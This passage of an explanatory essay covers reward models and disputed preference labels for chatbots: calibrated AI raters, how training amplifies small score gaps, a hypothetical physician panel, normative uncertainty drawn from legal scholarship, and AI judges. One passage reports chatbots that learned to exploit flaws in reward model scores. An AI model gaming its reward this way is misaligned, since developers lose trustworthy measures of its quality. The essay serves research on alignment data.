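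A model can also skip the scores and predict the vote directly. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained AI raters to state the probability that people would prefer one answer. In their most successful method, a rater that states probability p earns a reward of

$$1 - (p - y)^2$$

where y is 1 if the recorded vote went to that answer and 0 if it didn't. If 60% of people prefer the answer, saying 60% earns an average of 0.76 and saying 100% earns 0.60. One vote per pair is therefore enough to teach honest probabilities, as long as the model sees many similar pairs. Because this method doesn't assign each answer a score, it could also represent answers that raters can't rank.

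Li and colleagues tested the AI raters on 1,000 pairs with ten votes each. After training, a version of Google's Gemma model predicted the vote share with an average squared error of 0.076, compared with 0.084 from just rescaling the untrained model's confidence. The trained model's predictions were still typically off by about 28 percentage points, so the AI raters remained poor at predicting how divided a panel would be. Their agreement with the majority improved more, from 81% to 87%.

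The votes in that test came from another AI model, Gemini, playing different personas. Li and colleagues also tested their models on pairs judged by three human experts. The Gemma version agreed with the majority 73% of the time, and GPT-4 66%. So they measured how well the models matched the spread of views only on simulated people.

Halpern and colleagues tested how well their sets of models matched vote shares, mostly on human votes. On all four datasets, two to four models were enough to match the shares better than any single model that picks one answer per item. Such a model is easy to beat. If 60% of raters prefer A, choosing A gives a squared error of 0.16, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with soft labels could predict 60% and have no error. The experiment therefore doesn't show that several models match the votes better than one well-calibrated model would.

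### What training does to a small gap

Even a reward model that represents a split perfectly may produce a chatbot that ignores it. Let β be the weight of the penalty for drifting from the chatbot's starting version. In the ideal solution to the training problem, the odds of giving answer A rather than B become

$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(A)}{P_{\text{new}}(B)} = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(A)}{P_{\text{old}}(B)} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

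Suppose the chatbot originally gave A and B equally often, and the gap is 0.405. If β is 1, it will now give A 60% of the time, the same as the physicians' vote. A weaker penalty makes it give A more often, 69% of the time if β is 0.5 and 98% if β is 0.1.

Some developers instead have a chatbot write several answers and show the user the one with the highest score. The size of the gap between scores then makes no difference. If half of the chatbot's answers resemble A, half resemble B, and every A scores slightly higher than every B, a user who gets the best of 16 answers will see B only if all 16 resemble B. That happens about one time in 65,000.

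Whether this is bad depends on why the physicians disagreed. If a large panel split 60–40 because competent physicians made independent mistakes, A is almost certainly correct, and the chatbot should always give it. If both answers are acceptable, always giving A does little harm beyond a loss of variety. If the physicians form two camps with different but legitimate priorities, the chatbot will always follow the larger camp.

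Picking a single winner can make support look much more lopsided than it is. In Chua and colleagues' Malaysian study, answers in one position won on 57 of the 107 prompts, and answers in another won on only 14. Yet a majority accepted the answer in the first position on 79 prompts and the answer in the second on 73.

Soft labels may still help during training. Fang and colleagues trained chatbots against several of their reward models and judged the results with a separate AI reward model. The chatbots trained against the majority-label model and the mean-and-variance model without anchors soon got worse because they learned to exploit flaws in the scores. The chatbot trained against the version with anchors remained stable, and the one trained against the soft-label model avoided the rapid decline. These results reflect quality as measured by one AI judge and don't show whether the chatbots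 served people with different views.

A developer with a variance estimate can steer the chatbot away from disputed answers by scoring each answer near the bottom of its predicted range. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on data in which half of the labels were for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, without marking which was which. On prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. A model that predicted a distribution of scores and used the bottom of the range did so 13% of the time, with slightly lower accuracy on helpfulness (66% instead of 68%).

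Here the researchers knew that the safe answer was the right one. The same caution would do harm in their college admissions example, where information about the grant helps some students a lot and slightly annoys the rest. Because the value of that information varies widely and is low for the students it annoys, a cautious chatbot would leave it out.

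## Designing preference data for disputed items

A court must decide the cases before it, and its decisions bind the parties, whereas a developer building a dataset can record a tie, keep the votes without naming a winner, or drop the item. This and other differences affect which lessons developers can take from courts.

### Where rating differs from judging

A dataset can leave a disputed question open without picking a winner. A court can also leave a question open, but it still produces a result for the parties, even when it splits evenly. In 1996 the US Supreme Court divided four to four in *Lotus v. Borland*, over whether copyright protects a program's menu commands. Under the Court's rule for ties, the lower court's ruling for Borland stood, but the tie set no precedent. When the issue returned in *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Court ruled for Google on another ground and left the question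 open again. The legal scholar Cox (2023) notes in *The Uncertain Judge* that everyone had hoped for clarity after nearly thirty years of litigation.

Judges also work from the same statutes and precedents, explain their decisions, and know that a higher court may reverse them. Caputo points out that their reasons guide the judges who later treat the case as precedent. Most raters have a few pages of guidelines, give no reasons and never learn whether anyone disagreed. A developer who copies only majority voting from the courts leaves out the reasons and appeals, which do more to catch mistakes.

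Raters' mistakes also spread differently from judges' mistakes. Buyl and colleagues contrast a judge's high-stakes decisions with a rater's countless small ones, which nobody notices individually. One wrong label among 100,000 may have little effect, but if raters repeatedly make the same mistake, the chatbot will repeat it to everyone who asks a similar question.

A developer can postpone a decision only until the chatbot is in use, because the tired user will get some reply, even if it is a refusal or a question. If the developer drops every disputed item, the reward model will still score the alarming and reassuring answers, based on how closely they resemble answers to other questions. The chatbot will then favor one without anyone having considered which it should be.

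### What to record

Each of these records helps to answer a different question about a split:

| What to collect | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| A permanent code for each rater, with relevant background | Do the same people, or the same kinds of people, keep disagreeing? |
| Overlapping assignments | How often would another rater have decided differently? |
| Repeat ratings some weeks apart | Do raters repeat their own verdicts? |
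| A private vote before any discussion | Which side changed its mind? |
| Reasons | Did someone overlook a fact, or weigh it differently? |
| A "both acceptable" option | Did raters choose a winner only because they had to? |

"Both acceptable" and "I can't tell" should be separate options. A physician who chooses "both acceptable" has reached a conclusion about the answers, so combining the two options would confuse indeterminacy with uncertainty from the start.

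Raters' reasons are useful but incomplete. Cox (2023) argues in *Super-Dicta* that even an honest judge can't put all of her reasons into an opinion, because she is sometimes unsure which theory of judging is right. Raters' explanations can also be poor guides to their scores, as the experiment with business experts suggested. Asking a physician to mark the sentence that decided their rating may work better than asking for an essay, because a colleague can check that sentence for mistakes.

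Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2024), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that people label the same things differently depending on whether the question is factual or normative. "Does this answer leave out a serious cause?" and "Which answer should the user get?" therefore need separate labels, because a developer can't safely infer the second from the first.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend a small pilot to find out whether raters disagree because the task is badly designed, the instructions are unclear or their judgments differ. They also warn against fixing every disagreement with a stricter definition. In one study they describe, UCLA researchers pursued agreement about television violence so intently that their raters reached a consensus few viewers would have shared, with *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the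 same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

### More items or more raters

With a fixed budget, every extra rating of one item means one fewer rating of another. The best balance depends on what the developer wants to know.

Suppose physicians as a whole favor an answer 60 to 40. The share who favor it among five randomly chosen physicians will typically be off by about 22 percentage points, and the share among 20 by about 11. Measuring how divided physicians are on a particular item therefore takes many raters. But a developer who only wants to know which of two chatbots is better on average can usually learn more from rating a new item than from a second rating of an old one. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that studies with one rating per item ranked systems more consistently than studies with two ratings on half as many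 items.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) found more varied results in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They resampled real ratings to simulate two models, one that matched the human raters and one with 30% of its responses altered at random. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings needed to tell the two apart.

On DICES, the dataset of chatbot conversations rated for safety, comparing the full spread of labels took 1,000 ratings and worked best with 100 raters per item, while comparing majority labels took 5,000 ratings and worked best with 40 raters per item. On a dataset of toxic comments, one rating per item was best for comparing majority labels. The usual three to five ratings per item suited few of these cases. However, 1,000 ratings at 100 per item cover only ten conversations. That may be enough to detect random errors,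 but it can't represent everything users ask.

The simulations also show why raters need permanent ID codes. In the toxicity data, each rater had judged comments in batches of 20. In simulations that ignored this grouping, 500 ratings seemed enough to compare majority labels. Accounting for it raised the figure to 2,500, because 20 verdicts from one strict rater carry less information than 20 from different people.

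*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) gives the mathematics behind this. If m raters each judge n items, the variance of an average is

$$\frac{V_{\text{between raters}}}{m} + \frac{V_{\text{within raters}}}{mn}$$

Collecting more ratings from each person reduces only the error from variation within that person's verdicts. Suppose a developer is estimating how often physicians prefer the more cautious answer, with a variance of 0.04 between physicians and 0.20 within each physician's verdicts. With 1,000 ratings from ten physicians, the estimate will typically be off by 6.5 percentage points, compared with 2.4 points if the same number of ratings came from 100 physicians. Even unlimited ratings from the original ten would leave an error of 6.3 points.

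However, ten ratings are too few to learn much about any one physician. A reasonable compromise is to recruit many physicians, have them all rate a small common set of items, and spread the remaining ratings across many other items.

Adding raters eventually brings little benefit. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026), a study of how people label images, found that the gains from extra raters shrank after about six to eight. Agreement was lower when raters belonged to different "schools of thought" about how to label. Adding raters from both schools would give a more precise measure of that dispute but wouldn't settle it.

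AI ratings can help decide which prompts need more human raters. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), one person's choice matched the full panel's winner on 76% to 78% of prompts where AI ratings of the answers were furthest apart, but only 49% to 52% where they were closest. The paper suggests using two raters instead of three when the gap is wide, which saves a third of the cost on those prompts. Because the AI ratings may be wrong even when the gap is wide, developers should still send a random sample of those prompts to a full panel.

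Developers could pay for some of the extra ratings by collecting fewer new items. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a starting set hardly improved a reward model, while adding curated pairs did improve it. Its labels cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, so re-rating was cheap. Experts who need an hour for each comparison, as they did for GDPval, cost far more, so a developer could probably afford to re-rate only a sample of the items on which they disagree.

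### One batch of 100 disputed items

In a hypothetical example, five physicians compare pairs of answers from a medical chatbot and split three to two on 100 of the pairs.

Three weeks later, the same five physicians judge these pairs again, with the answers in reverse order. This time they are unanimous on 32. Physicians choosing at random would be unanimous on about six, so the developer asks a sixth physician to check all 32 and accepts the 28 on which the sixth agrees. In one of these, two physicians had missed that an answer gave twice the safe dose of a painkiller.

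For the other 72 pairs, two people who know the guidelines' purpose separately rewrite the unclear passages. Ten new physicians judge each pair, five under each version. On 24 pairs, at least nine of the ten choose the same answer. Random choices would produce that much agreement on only one or two pairs. Many of the disputes over these 24 pairs were about whether to repeat a warning the user had already received.

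Ten family doctors and ten emergency physicians then judge each of the remaining 48 pairs. On 16 of them, the two specialties differ by at least 60 percentage points in their support for an answer, for example eight of ten against two of ten. Chance alone would produce a gap that large on fewer than one of the 48 pairs.

On 20 of the remaining 32 pairs, most physicians mark both answers as acceptable. On the other 12, physicians firmly prefer opposite answers, and nothing in their recorded backgrounds predicts which answer they prefer.

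| Result | Pairs | What to give the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on re-rating | 28 | One winner |
| Agreed under both rewritten rules | 24 | One winner, with the new rule on record |
| Split by specialty | 16 | Separate scores for each specialty |
| Both acceptable | 20 | No winner between the two, but both above clearly worse answers |
| Firm split with no visible pattern | 12 | The share of votes, or nothing until better evidence arrives |

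The most harmful mistake would be to treat a dangerous error as a legitimate difference of opinion. Suppose the emergency physicians had all learned an outdated dose that appears in one of the 16 pairs. Scoring each specialty separately would preserve that dose as their specialty's view, and a chatbot that followed their scores would recommend it. The reverse mistake, naming a winner between two acceptable answers, usually makes the chatbot's answers somewhat less varied. It can also impose one specialty's priorities on everyone, which is more serious but seldom as dangerous as a wrong dose. The developer should therefore check any pair that involves a dose or an emergency against medical evidence before putting it in one of the last three groups.

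The 52 pairs with a single winner need spot checks too, because the physicians may share a misconception and nobody has much reason to look at a pair again once it has a winner.

The extra work took 2,212 ratings, enough to have five physicians judge each of 442 new pairs. A developer with 10,000 disputed pairs would probably run the procedure on a random sample. A sample of 100 would put the share of disputes that disappear on re-rating at roughly 19% to 37%. The share of pairs with two acceptable answers would also give a starting estimate of indeterminacy for Fischman's curve.

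### Deciding without knowing which view is right

After all these tests, a developer may still not know whether a particular split has a correct answer. Judges have a similar problem when they know the facts, the law and the competing theories of judging but are unsure which theory is right. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) calls this normative uncertainty and applies the idea to machines. Cox distinguishes it from disagreement because a judge sitting alone can also be uncertain in this way.

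Cox shows why we can't simply follow whichever theory seems most likely to be correct. A judge might give 45% credence to a theory that supports ruling B, and 30% and 25% to two theories that both support ruling A. Following the most likely theory means choosing B, which the judge thinks is 55% likely to be wrong. This approach also ignores how serious each mistake would be. If A is a slight mistake under a theory with 90% credence, and B is a terrible one under a theory with 10% credence, A may be the more sensible choice.

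One alternative is to score each ruling under every theory, multiply each score by the judge's credence in that theory, and add up the results. Cox tries this on *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the Supreme Court struck down racial segregation in public schools. A precedent from 1896 had allowed "separate but equal" facilities. An imaginary judge, Diomedes, mostly believes in originalism, which here means following the drafters' understanding of the Constitution:

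| | Common law approach (20%) | Originalism (70%) | Natural law (10%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandon the precedent | 8 | 3 | 10 | 4.7 |
| Follow the precedent | 2 | 6 | 0 | 4.6 |

Diomedes should vote to abandon the precedent, even though his preferred theory supports keeping it. But raising the score for following the precedent under originalism from 6 to 7 would be enough to bring that option's total to 5.3 and make it win. Cox doesn't defend this method as the solution, because it requires all the theories to measure rightness on the same scale, and they may not.

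The same calculation works for preference data. Suppose one answer warns about a drug interaction and the other doesn't. A developer might think it 25% likely that the warning is required, 50% likely that both answers are acceptable, and 25% likely that the choice depends on the panel's priorities:

| | Warning required (25%) | Both acceptable (50%) | Depends on panel (25%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
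| Train the chatbot to warn | 10 | 8 | 6 | 8.0 |
| Treat the answers as tied | 0 | 10 | 10 | 7.5 |

Training the chatbot to warn scores highest, even though the developer sees only a 25% chance that the warning is required. But someone who worries more about imposing one group's priorities might change the 6 to a 2. Warning would then score 7.0, and the tie would score higher. The choice therefore depends on how bad it is to impose one group's priorities, which the calculation can't settle.

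When theories don't share a scale, the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord propose a Borda count, in which each theory's ranking of the options is weighted by the credence in that theory. With only two options, this is a weighted majority vote. It would choose the tie by 75% to 25%, however dangerous a missing warning might be. For medical advice, a rough comparison of the stakes seems better than ignoring them.

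In the later article, Cox also discusses how much to decide in advance, or the "scope of choice." Drivers are better off deciding beforehand not to swerve for squirrels, because they won't have time to think when one appears. Other decisions can wait until more is known. A developer could decide in advance that a chatbot must mention the signs of a stroke, but leave open how bluntly it discusses a poor prognosis.

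For such open questions, the chatbot can ask the user. Cox points to research on "assistance games," in which a machine starts out unsure of what a person wants, acts cautiously and asks questions. The physicians disagreed because they lacked information that one question to the tired user might provide. But if someone describes the signs of a stroke, the chatbot should tell them to call an ambulance before asking anything else.

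### Who chooses the panel

Developers can pick their raters, which lets them influence how disputed items are labeled. Suppose physicians favor answer A 60 to 40, and a developer prefers B. A random panel of five would choose B by majority vote about 32% of the time. If the developer could convene three panels and keep the result it liked, it could get B about 68% of the time. To rule this out, a developer can publish the pool and the method of drawing raters before voting begins, and keep every panel's votes.

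Kraus and Kroll recommend sampling raters from a system's users when those users need to agree with its decisions. They tested this on two filters that block controversial questions to a workplace chatbot. They showed 86 people who resembled the chatbot's users questions that only the stricter filter had blocked, and analyzed the answers of the 80 who passed an attention check. Most participants judged that most of the questions called for a subjective or value-based answer, so Kraus and Kroll chose the stricter filter.

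But nobody asked the participants whether the chatbot should refuse such questions. Someone can recognize a question as value-based and still want an answer. Balagopalan and colleagues identified this gap between factual and normative labels. Choosing representative raters helps only if the developer asks them about the decision it will make.

Coyne's proposal to divide the rating task between experts and other people suits the 16 pairs on which the specialties disagreed. Physicians could remove the answers that are medically wrong, and a panel of patients could choose among the rest. If the developer makes the final choice, it should say so rather than present the result as the physicians' judgment.

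### AI judges on the panel

Developers increasingly use AI models to judge answers because the models are faster and cheaper than people. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of when this is justified. It needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the AI judge matches the remaining raters at least as well as that person does, with some allowance for the AI's lower cost. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed with at least one prompting method. Newer models would probably do better. A developer who tries many models and prompts should confirm the best combination on fresh items, since one may pass by luck.

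Passing the test doesn't mean an AI judge can replace a person on disputed items. Suppose physicians split 60 to 40 on every item, and an AI judge always chooses the majority's answer. It will agree with a randomly chosen physician 60% of the time, while two randomly chosen physicians will agree only 52% of the time. The AI judge looks better than a human rater because it never takes the minority's side.

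If this AI judge replaces two of the five physicians on a panel, the majority's answer wins unless all three remaining physicians reject it, which raises its chance of winning from 68% to 94%. This is an improvement if the minority is making random mistakes, but it suppresses the minority's view if the two groups have different, legitimate priorities. Calderon and colleagues include a version of their test that takes minority opinions into account, which would suit disputed items better.

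Five copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so they aren't five independent raters. A developer should record AI votes separately and count each model at most once. In the batch of 100 pairs, an AI judge would be most useful at the first step, where it could point out the doubled dose and let a physician confirm the mistake. On the 16 pairs that divided the specialties, it could predict how family doctors or emergency physicians would vote, but it couldn't decide whose priorities the chatbot should follow.
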